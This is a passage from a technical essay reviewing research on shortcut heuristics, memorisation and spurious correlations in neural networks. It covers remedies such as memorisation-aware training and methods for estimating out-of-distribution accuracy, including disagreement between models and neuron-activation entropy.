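Without the noise, the classifier learns the shortcut and soon gets the regular examples right. The remaining loss comes from the exceptions, which the classifier can only fit by moving weight to the intended feature. It ends up classifying both groups correctly. With the noise, it can fit each exception through that example's own noise, so the training loss falls to zero without the classifier having to rely on the intended feature.

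Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for large training sets. Without the noise, accuracy on new examples approaches 100%. With enough noise coordinates and a strong enough shortcut, the classifier follows the shortcut. They conclude that spurious correlations alone do not always cause poor generalisation, and that the harm comes from combining them with memorisation. This holds in their setting, where the training set always contains exceptions to the shortcut. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the max-margin classifier in the worked example relied on the shortcut even with no exceptions to memorise.

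Their remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), makes exceptions count for more. Two auxiliary networks each train on a random half of the data, so every example gets a prediction from a network that has not seen it. For an exception, this held-out prediction usually follows the heuristic and is wrong. MAT turns the predictions into calibrated probabilities p̄ and trains the final network, with output scores f(x), on

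loss = −ln [softmax(f(x) + ln p̄(x))] for the correct class.

Suppose a training set has 90 regular examples and ten exceptions, and p̄ gives a probability of 0.9 to the label the shortcut indicates. Before the final network has learned anything, the formula gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for a regular example and 0.1 for an exception. Each example changes the weights in proportion to one minus that probability. The regular examples therefore change the shortcut's weight in one direction by a total proportional to 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the exceptions change it in the other direction by a total proportional to 10 × 0.9 = 9. These changes cancel, while all 100 examples move the intended feature's weight in the same direction.

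Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on four datasets, using group labels only to choose the training settings:

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average / worst group | MAT: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 90.4% / 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.4% / 90.5% |
| MNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 79.4% / 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% / 69.5% | 84.3% / 74.0% |

Without group labels, MAT raised worst-group accuracy from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments. An earlier method that uses the same kind of held-out predictions to divide the data into groups did as well as MAT on Waterbirds and better on CivilComments (72.2%), so much of the benefit probably comes from the held-out predictions rather than MAT's particular loss.

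They also estimated leave-one-out scores for the Waterbirds training images. After ordinary training, images of birds against the unusual background had higher scores than the others. After MAT, scores were lower overall and similar in both groups. A measure of example-level memorisation would have ranked the two networks correctly in this case, because the heuristic had exceptions and the ordinarily trained network had memorised them.

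As with benign overfitting, though, the amount a model memorises is a poor guide to how much memorisation harms its performance on new data. In a small regression task, Bayat and colleagues trained three models until each fitted the same kind of noisy targets almost exactly. The models differed only in how much example-specific noise their inputs contained. The model with a little input noise followed the true curve everywhere except at the training points. The model with ten times as much learned the curve only partly. The model with no input noise had to distort its whole output to fit each target, and it failed on new data.

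### Whether exceptions have their own neurons

If a network kept its exceptions apart from its general rule, researchers could measure the two separately. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for this separation in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. When the team switched off the one to three channels with the largest gradients for a given group, training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points for birds on their usual background, but by up to 11.96 points for birds on the unusual one.

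These channels seem to help the network recognise particular training images. When You and colleagues altered them, the unusual groups' training accuracy fell in nearly every variant of the experiment, while their test accuracy stayed fairly stable. The network had classified only 48% and 70% of these groups' training images correctly before the change, so the groups might have been easier to disturb in general, but then their test accuracy would have fallen too.

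In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separate stored examples by how strongly the loss curves along different directions in the weights. The loss curves sharply around a single memorised example, but in a different direction for each example. When curvature is averaged over many examples, these directions look flat, while the directions that many inputs share remain curved. High curvature therefore suggests memorisation when measured on one example, but shared computation when measured over a whole dataset.

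An image classifier was trained with 10% random labels. Removing the flat directions from two of its layers reduced the share of random labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and it then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images. Its validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The separation was less clean in OLMo-2 7B, a language model. The same kind of edit reduced word-for-word recall of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Logical reasoning kept 95–106% of its original accuracy, but arithmetic kept only 66–74%. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised the sums or whether precise calculation depends on directions that few inputs use. If the second explanation is right, the method would misclassify a narrow heuristic as a memorised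 example. A heuristic that covers 90% of the training data would presumably be classified as shared computation and survive the edit.

Memorised text may be easier to remove from a model when it is unlike the rest of the training data. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that planted, atypical sequences can be removed from a language model with little damage, whereas removing memorised natural text tends to harm the model's general abilities. The paper also shows, in a simplified model, that training can store natural text by reusing general features rather than unrelated directions, even when those directions are available.

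### Wrong answers stored in working neurons

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined this reuse by training small transformers from scratch on data in which 5% of the answers were wrong. One task was to add two four-digit numbers. The other was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires knowing that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen. The networks reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and also answered nearly all new questions correctly.

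The addition network first learned to add. By training step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen the correct answers to those sums. After step 5,000 it started to switch to the wrong answers, but it still computed the correct sum. Du and colleagues read predictions from the layer before last and found the correct digit for about 50% of these sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the prediction was the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%.

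In the two-hop task, a network could in principle memorise the wrong answer to a question without working out who the person in the middle is. But when Du and colleagues removed the information about that person (Drew, in the example) from the network's internal activity, the network became noticeably worse at recalling the wrong answers, so it had evidently been using that information to recall them. Its performance on new questions fell even more.

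Individual neurons show how the addition network does this. For 3536 + 4028, the correct sum is 7564, but the training label was 6108. Before memorisation, one neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorisation, its pattern was much the same, but its activation for 3536 + 4028 had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such small local deviations "outlier heuristics".

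To test whether these deviations cause the wrong answers, they used activation patching. They ran the final network but replaced one layer's neuron activations with those of an earlier checkpoint on the same input. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers and had little effect on new sums, which the patched network answered with 100% accuracy. As a control, they inserted activations from a different, randomly chosen sum with a wrong label. Even this had only a mild effect in the lower layers, so those layers matter less for both kinds of answer.

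The two functions therefore share neurons, but someone with an earlier checkpoint can still undo the memorisation. Without one, it is hard to tell which activations are abnormal. These networks also had no shortcut to learn. Their general computation was correct addition, and the "heuristics" are partial rules that together give the right sum. Memorised exceptions to a real shortcut may also be stored in the shortcut's neurons, but these experiments do not test that.

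### Arithmetic as a collection of narrow rules

The idea of neurons as partial rules comes from Nikankin and colleagues. In the language model Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for simple arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern, such as an even first number. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that type applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy did not fall further, partly because several unrelated rules support each answer.

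Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered problems had more matching neurons on average, but the combined contribution of those neurons to the right answer was slightly weaker. A measure that predicted errors where the model had few matching heuristics would therefore have wrongly rated the correctly answered problems as more likely to fail.

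Later research has not settled whether these rules are the whole mechanism. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining helices, which is much closer to a single algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for different digit positions and treats a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open question. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

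Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the arithmetic neurons of three Llama models in plain sums, Python code and word problems. The same small core of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying the core neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of shared neurons, not from separate circuits. However, the copied activations may carry the finished answer, since they come from a run that solved the same problem. If their conclusion is right, we cannot tell whether a model will apply its heuristics successfully to a given input just by knowing which heuristics it contains.

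### More shortcut in the data, less in the model

The share of training examples that obey a heuristic can be a poor measure of how much of the heuristic the model has learned. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a case in which the two move in opposite directions.

They trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied the share of training examples on which the two agree. A run counted as generalising robustly if it ever classified all of 2,048 sequences on which the shortcut is wrong correctly. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of 30 (a head is a unit that passes information between positions in the sequence):

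| Share of examples obeying the shortcut | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 23 |

With one layer, a higher share trapped the networks on the shortcut. With two layers, the success rate rose from 0% to 77%. At a share of 0.90, the successful two-layer networks first learned the shortcut, getting nearly all the exceptions wrong, and later learned the sum.

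Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut helps because, once the network is confident on the regular examples, they produce almost no gradient and the exceptions dominate. When 90% of the examples were regular, the exceptions' average gradient was 8.8 times as large as that of the regular examples in one-layer networks and 16.8 times as large in two-layer ones. The first figure is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the two groups' total gradients must roughly cancel whenever training settles. With nine regular examples for every exception, the exceptions' average gradient must then be about nine times as large. The higher ratio in two-layer networks fits the mechanism better, but it varied widely between runs, and Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

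Greater depth did not always help. In a version with three classes, where the shortcut was again the largest number, a one-layer network succeeded in 15 of 30 runs, while no two-layer configuration succeeded in more than eight. With smaller numbers, which make the task easier, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs at every share. Some successes were also temporary. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer runs reached a perfect score at a share of 0.90, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

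Even so, the main result is a warning for anyone who tests generalisation measures. A measure that rises steadily with the share of shortcut-consistent data would have a τ of 1 with the proportion of failed runs for the one-layer networks in the table, but −1 for the two-layer ones. The same data can also produce models that rely on a shortcut to different degrees, as with MAT and ordinary training on Waterbirds, or the hundred BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Researchers therefore have to test each trained model on examples where the heuristic fails. Bansal and colleagues did this for their planted heuristics, so their τ values are unaffected, but the problem remains for any reading of α as the amount of heuristic inside a network.

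The two-layer networks at a share of 0.50 also failed for a different reason from the trapped ones. The shortcut carries no information at that share, so they cannot have failed by relying on it. They may have memorised training examples instead. Their average sharpness at the end of training was about 95, against about 40 for those at 0.90, where most runs succeeded. Sharpness varied so much between runs, and matched success so poorly in other comparisons, that Chou and Hoang do not claim that it predicts success.

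### Two amounts on one scale

Suppose that a network with two classes to choose from follows a heuristic on a share h of fresh inputs, guesses on a share m because it memorised examples instead of learning a rule, and follows the intended rule on the rest. If the heuristic is right with probability s wherever the network uses it,

error = h(1 − s) + m/2.

Let s be 0.9 on P and 0.1 on Q, and take two networks:

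| Network | h | m | Error on P | Error on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 26% | 34% |

A is better on P and B is better on Q. Any single score ranks one of them first, so its ranking is wrong for one of the two distributions. A score that combines h and m has to weight one against the other, and the right weight depends on the distribution. Reliance on the heuristic does 0.2 times as much damage as the same amount of guessing on P, but 1.8 times as much on Q. The problem is worse if h and m move the score in opposite directions, as they do with the entropy of neuron activity, because a network with both faults can then have the same score as a network with neither.

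One number is enough to rank models when the amounts of memorised examples and heuristics rise and fall together, as they apparently did when MAT replaced ordinary training on Waterbirds. It is also enough for someone who knows Q and can measure error on it directly. Neither condition holds for a measure that has to rank unfamiliar models from their weights and training data.

We also cannot infer m from the number of memorised examples. Du and colleagues' addition network had memorised about 2,000 sums, but its m was close to zero.

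Memorisation is desirable in some tasks. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) considers training data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random "facts" that the model should remember, much as a language model should know both regular and irregular verbs. The data are the same as in ordinary experiments with noisy labels, but Farné and colleagues score the rule and the facts separately. After tuning, many versions of kernel ridge regression, a standard method, achieve the lowest possible error on the rule, but far fewer do so while also recalling every fact. A ranking by error on the rule alone would treat all these versions as equal.

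## What information a measure needs to tell a heuristic from the intended rule

In Colored MNIST at full heuristic strength, a network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape give the same answer for every image that P can produce. More data from P, labelled or not, will not separate them, because any score computed from their answers to it will be the same for both. To tell them apart, a measure has to use something else, such as their weights or their answers to images that P cannot produce.

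To rank the networks, a measure needs information about both the rule each network follows and the rule that works on Q. If Q contains digits in random colours, for example, the colour network is the worse one when the labels follow shape but the better one when they follow colour.

Exceptions to the colour heuristic make the problem easier, because a network that relies on colour alone gets them wrong and so scores lower on an ordinary test set than a network that classifies perfectly by shape. The difficulty remains when exceptions are very rare, or when networks rely on a heuristic to different degrees but have nearly the same error on P, as the hundred BERT models did.

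### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general form of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know P completely, including its labels, and know exactly which inputs occur in Q, but not their labels. We can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on Q only if this knowledge leaves only one possible labelling of Q. If two labellings remain possible, a classifier that follows one of them is either right everywhere or wrong wherever the two differ, and we cannot tell which. Estimating accuracy on Q is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best predictor for Q.

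So no single method works for every kind of shift. Suppose that half the patients in P are ill, and that 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have a cough. A classifier that calls every coughing patient ill has an error of 20%. On Q, 78% of patients have a cough. If illness is more common in Q but the same proportions of ill and healthy patients have a cough as in P, the error falls to 14%. If instead patients with a cough are as likely to be ill as in P, and so are patients without one, the error rises to about 22%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so no method can be right about both.

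Methods that use unlabelled data from Q must therefore assume something about the shift. Garg and colleagues propose one based on the network's confidence, which can be the probability it gives to its preferred class. It has three steps:

1. Measure the network's error on labelled held-out data from P.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of these examples with confidence below t equals that error.
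3. Run the network on unlabelled data from Q and take the share with confidence below t as the estimated error.

Estimates from a related confidence score were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected ImageNet photographs. They were off by 18.3 points on one set of objects whose classes included kinds that were not in the training data.

Garg and colleagues also prove that the method can work when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Their linear classifier uses a perfectly reliable intended feature and a shortcut that agrees with the label more often on P than on Q. When the two features conflict, they partly cancel and the output is weaker, so errors and low confidence occur only in these cases. Such cases are more common on Q, so errors and low confidence increase in proportion and the estimate remains correct. The proof requires the classifier to give some weight to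 the intended feature, and that feature to vary over the same range on P and Q. If the range shrinks on Q, the method can overestimate accuracy.

The worked example with a hundred training examples shows how much the first condition matters. For the max-margin solution, the output has a size of 0.86 on fresh examples where the shortcut holds and 0.14 where it fails. Any threshold between these values correctly estimates the error as 10% on P and 90% on Q. The shortcut solution has the same two error rates, but it depends entirely on the shortcut, so every fresh output has a size of 1 and the method wrongly gives the same estimate for P and Q.

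Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier estimators tend to overestimate accuracy, and do so most when the shift is large. They compute a cautious upper limit instead. Using the network's own internal features, they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on P and to disagree with it as much as possible on Q. Apart from a term for sampling error,

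error on Q ≤ error on P + (disagreement with critic on Q − disagreement with critic on P).

The limit holds if the true rule would not produce a larger difference than the critic does. In tests on many image datasets, it held almost every time.

For Colored MNIST, however, the limit would probably flag both networks. A critic that uses shape agrees with the colour network on P but disagrees with it on about half of a set of randomly coloured digits, and a critic that uses colour does the same with the shape network. As long as both features can still be read from inside both networks, each network gets a limit of about 50%, although only the colour network performs that badly on the randomly coloured digits.

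### Agreement between independently trained models

A second network can also provide information. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, 2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often the two disagreed on unlabelled images. The disagreement rate was close to the test error. For CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their initial weights, average disagreement was 30.7% and average error was 33.7%.

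The proposed explanation is calibration. Across all inputs where a share q of the trained networks answers A and the rest answer B, two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If the networks are calibrated as a group, A is the correct answer for a share q of these inputs. Networks answering B are wrong on those inputs and networks answering A are wrong on the others, so the average error is also 2q(1 − q).

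A heuristic that all the networks share breaks this equality. If every network classifies digits by colour, they never disagree about randomly coloured digits, but half their answers are wrong. The BERT models came close to this on passive sentences. Each was wrong on at least 96% of them, so any two models could disagree on at most 8%.

The method assumes calibration on Q, and checking this requires labels from Q, as Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested the method on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, disagreement roughly matched error for pretrained networks, except in three combinations of training and test domain. Kirsch and Gal (2022) add in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when an estimate is most needed.

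*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares agreement on P with agreement on Q across many pairs of networks. When the relationship is linear, accuracy on P and accuracy on Q usually lie on nearly the same line, so a user can estimate accuracy on Q without labels for Q. For satellite images, the slopes were 0.954 for agreement and 0.952 for accuracy. For tumour images from a new hospital, neither relationship was close to linear, so a user could at least see that accuracy on P was not a reliable guide. But networks that all use colour would agree almost perfectly on both distributions, so a user could not detect the problem from their agreement.

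One remedy is to make the networks differ on purpose. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that look for several rules that fit the training data but use different features. Disagreement between such rules shows that the training data are consistent with more than one rule, but not which rule is intended.

### Several environments or a named suspect

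Training data from several sources can supply some of the missing information. Suppose colour matches the label for 95% of images from one source and 80% from another. The colour network's error rises from 5% on the first source to 20% on the second, while the shape network's stays the same, so a measure could penalise networks whose error varies. This works only if the heuristic's reliability varies between the available sources and the intended rule's does not. If every hospital in the training data used its metal tokens in the same way, comparing hospitals would not help to detect a network that relied on the tokens.

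Training networks on this principle has had modest results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports significant gains only when the planted correlation was extreme, and even then the networks did much worse than they would have without the correlation. On popular benchmarks, ordinary training often gives the best accuracy on Q. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the benchmarks, most of which do not seem to contain shifts that make a spurious feature harmful. A signal too weak to improve training might still help to rank trained networks.

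The problem is much simpler if someone can name the heuristic. Researchers can then divide labelled data into examples where the heuristic gives the right answer and examples where it fails, and compare a network's accuracy on the two parts. If P contains no examples where the heuristic fails, they can construct some, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. The person who names the heuristic supplies the judgement that the task should not depend on it, because neither the training data nor the network contains that judgement. However, the test covers only the heuristics that someone has named.

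### Suspicion of simple rules

For unknown heuristics, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) propose in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* that if a problem has resisted engineers for decades, a very simple solution to it is probably a shortcut. They therefore train a network too small to learn the intended rule and treat good results from it as a sign of a shortcut.

On a version of Colored MNIST, a one-layer linear model reached 97.0% accuracy on coloured test digits and a 56-layer network reached 99.9%. On ordinary digits, their accuracies fell to 61.7% and 38.4%. The small gap on coloured digits was meant to warn of a shortcut, but the gap was also fairly small when both models were trained and tested on ordinary digits, where they reached 90.8% and 99.6%. Without this second comparison, a reader would have to decide whether a gap of 2.9 points is suspicious. The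 contrast was clearer for small photographs in 200 classes, where a simple network reached 70.1% when each class had its own planted texture and 8.5% when it did not.

The same small network can also identify the training examples that contain a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues put a coloured line in 30% of the images in two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and gave each image a weight of one minus the probability that the small network assigned to the correct label. These weights identified with 91.5% accuracy which images had the line. Weights from a large network were 70.0% accurate, no better than assuming that no image had the line. The method therefore depends on choosing a network of the right size, and they know of no simple procedure that guarantees this.

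The presumption is hard to turn into a measure for ranking networks, because a warning about a dataset applies equally to every network trained on it. Reversing a complexity measure, so that simple solutions score badly, would also reward memorisation. In the worked example, it would rank pure memorisation first, ahead of the intended rule, because memorisation has the largest norm. A measure based on simplicity would need a rough estimate of the intended rule's complexity, so that it could penalise solutions that are simpler or more complex than that.

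Dagaev and colleagues distrust rules that are simple functions of the pixels. Rosenfeld and Garg presume that the true rule is reasonably simple, but they mean a simple function of features that a deep network has already computed, so their presumption does not contradict that distrust.

### Evidence from inside the network

Two networks that agree on all of P can still differ internally, so a measure can use their weights, the diversity of their neurons' activity or their circuits. Such a measure needs no data from Q, but it assumes that heuristics leave a recognisable trace and that different heuristics shift the measure in the same direction relative to the intended rule. The norm fails the second condition. In the worked example, the shortcut solution had a smaller norm than the intended rule, but a larger one when the sizes of the two features were swapped.

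A network may also contain a heuristic without using it much. Qiu and colleagues trained networks that kept the units for the shortcut even after learning the intended rule perfectly. An internal measure would have to show what those units contribute to the answer, and someone would still have to decide whether the task allows that contribution.

### When accuracy on P is enough

Researchers have to decide what the ranking should predict before they choose a source of information. "Performance on new data" is too vague, because accuracy on P already predicts performance on some kinds of new data almost perfectly.

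Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the two accuracies for more than 3,000 models of many types. After they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often fell on a straight line. They report the fit as R², the share of the variation in accuracy on Q that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Data from Q | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
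| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same images with random noise | 0.44 |

The line also disappeared for tumour images from a new hospital. Networks that scored 95% on P scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on Q. The hospitals stained and imaged tissue differently, so some networks may have relied on features of the staining, but Miller and colleagues did not test for this.

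In their simple theory of the straight lines, two classes form round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. A random direction is almost at right angles to the one that any given linear classifier uses, so the movement hardly changes the order of the classifiers. The straight-line relationship can fail when the direction depends on the classifiers. Recolouring digits is a shift of this kind for networks that use colour, because it changes the feature they depend on.

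These results affect which shifts researchers should use to test a measure. On the first four shifts in the table, any measure that tracks accuracy on P will appear to predict accuracy on Q, as the path norm did in Vedantam and colleagues' experiment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that a shift suited to revealing reliance on spurious features should not show a strong positive relationship between the two accuracies.

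A strong positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within a subset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from another hospital system. The correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the new images on which the correlation was as low as possible, and found 55,000 of about 71,000 on which it was −0.60. They chose the images with one group of models and computed the correlation with another, so the result was not just an effect of fitting the subset to particular models. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified, so the subset was not simply the hardest images.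 The search does not identify the features responsible, so the reversal suggests a heuristic but does not prove that there is one.

### Whether one shifted test set can stand for others

If models that resist one shift also resisted others, we could design a measure for robustness in general. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this on natural language inference with language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others at many points during training. They predicted accuracy on each test set from accuracy on P, then checked whether the differences between actual and predicted accuracy were correlated across test sets.

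Correlations between test sets followed no clear pattern. Two sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The test sets also ranked models differently by final accuracy. After training on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, the largest OPT model beat the largest OLMo2 model by 76.8% to 60.7% on SciTail, a set based on science questions. On PAWS, where the paired sentences have very similar wording and guessing would give 50%, the OPT model scored 49.7% and the OLMo2 model scored 69.6%.

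The correlations come from successive stages of the same training runs, and neighbouring stages resemble each other, so some of the strong correlations may be due to chance. That makes it risky to interpret the correlation between any particular pair of test sets. The overall pattern still counts against the idea of general robustness, which would have produced mostly positive correlations.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, asked whether popular shifted test sets reveal known heuristics. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. For each of five shortcuts, they divided SQuAD's validation set into questions that the shortcut can solve and questions that it cannot, and measured the relative drop in accuracy. One shortcut is to choose an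 answer close to words from the question, and another is to expect answers of a certain length. The table gives Kendall's τ between the ranking by accuracy on each test set and the ranking by reliance on shortcuts:

| Test set | Average of five shortcuts | Closeness to question words | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
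| SQuAD (data from P) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.47 |

Accuracy on two of the five shifted sets is a poor indicator of reliance on these shortcuts, and a much worse one than accuracy on P. Accuracy on the other three is a slightly better indicator than accuracy on P, but with ten models the difference between 0.70 and 0.81 means that only two or three pairs are ordered differently. Accuracy does not rank models well by their reliance on answer length on any of the test sets, although this shortcut caused the largest drop in every model, between 10% and 17%. A researcher who validated a measure against TriviaQA would learn something about one heuristic but almost nothing about the other.

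One possible reason is that the shifted sets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD, so relying on those shortcuts may even improve accuracy. Štefánik and colleagues trained models on each set and found that those trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. Shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best test set for revealing them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual text formats in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also affect the rankings.

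### Requirements for a measure

A measure of heuristic memorisation therefore has to meet several requirements before its τ means much:

- It names a heuristic, or a distribution Q on which particular features stop predicting the label. "Robustness" is not specific enough, since the same two models can change places between test sets.
- It uses information that can differ between two networks with the same answers on P, and it states the assumption that connects this information to the named heuristic.
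- It fixes in advance whether a high value is good or bad. A measure that rises for one heuristic and falls for another can't rank unfamiliar networks.
- It ranks networks correctly when their error on P is nearly the same. Otherwise, it may only be a costly substitute for an ordinary test set.

Researchers who can name the heuristic can also test for it directly, which will often be more reliable than using a measure. A measure is still useful if labelled exceptions are expensive to collect, or if researchers can validate it on known heuristics and then apply it to similar ones they have not yet found. The second use requires evidence that a measure that works on one heuristic also works on others, which a high τ on a single planted heuristic does not provide.

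## Measuring the diversity of neuron activations

Bansal and colleagues propose two measures, requiring inputs but no labels, of how diverse a network's neuron activity is. On planted heuristics and shuffled labels, these measures ranked models more consistently than the weight norms did. They were much less successful on Bias-in-Bios, the only natural heuristic for which the paper reports τ.

### Entropy and mutual information

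The experimenters run S unlabelled inputs, such as 10,000 test images, through a trained network and record each neuron's activation, the number it passes to the next layer. This gives a list of S numbers for each neuron.

Entropy measures how varied one neuron's list is. Bansal and colleagues divide the range of the neuron's activations into equal bins, usually 100, and find the share p of inputs that falls in each bin. The entropy is

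H = p₁ log(1/p₁) + p₂ log(1/p₂) + …,

with one term per bin. With logarithms to base 2, it is in bits. A neuron that puts half the inputs in one bin and half in another has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that spreads them evenly over 100 bins has about 6.6 bits.

Mutual information measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about another's:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two activations taken as a pair. It is zero if the neurons are unrelated.

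Here is an invented example with eight coloured digits and two networks of two neurons each. One network classifies by colour and the other has memorised the images one by one. There are four bins, and the table gives the bin into which each activation falls:

| Image | Colour network: A | Colour network: B | Memorising network: A | Memorising network: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
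| Green 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Green 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Red 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Red 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Red 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the colour network, each neuron uses two bins equally, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. Only two different pairs of bins occur, so the joint entropy is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In the memorising network, neuron A uses four bins equally (2 bits) and neuron B uses two (1 bit). All eight pairs are different, so the joint entropy is 3 bits and the mutual information is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 bits. The memorising network has the higher average entropy, 1.5 bits against 1, and the lower mutual information.

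Bins work less well for real pairs of neurons. Two neurons with 100 bins each have 10,000 possible pairs of bins, and a few thousand inputs would leave most of them empty, which makes unrelated neurons look related. Bansal and colleagues instead use an estimator based on nearest neighbours. It treats each input as a point on a graph, with one neuron's activation on each axis, and has three steps:

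1. For each point, find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour, where distance means the larger of the differences along the two axes.
2. Count the points within ε of it along the first axis (n_x) and along the second (n_y), including the point itself.
3. Compute I(X; Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(S) − average of [ψ(n_x) + ψ(n_y)] over all points.

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm, so each point contributes roughly ln(kS / (n_x n_y)). Suppose S is 1,000 and k is 3. If the neurons are unrelated, both counts are typically around 55 and the estimate is close to zero. If the neurons always rise and fall together, both counts are around 3 and the estimate is about 5.8.

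To rank models, Bansal and colleagues average the entropy over all neurons and the mutual information over all pairs of neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs.

### Why a heuristic might make neurons alike

A network that classifies by colour has to represent only one distinction. Its neurons can all respond to that distinction and ignore everything else, so each neuron's activation takes few values and can be used to predict the others. A network that has to fit shuffled labels must tell apart images that look almost the same, so it needs neurons that respond in many different ways.

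Bansal and colleagues first saw this pattern in networks trained on the concentric circles. The sign-reading network had lower entropy than the network trained on the plain version, and more pairs of neurons with high mutual information. The network trained on shuffled labels had higher entropy and mostly low mutual information. They predicted that in larger networks, too, heuristic memorisation would lower entropy and raise mutual information, while example-level memorisation would do the reverse.

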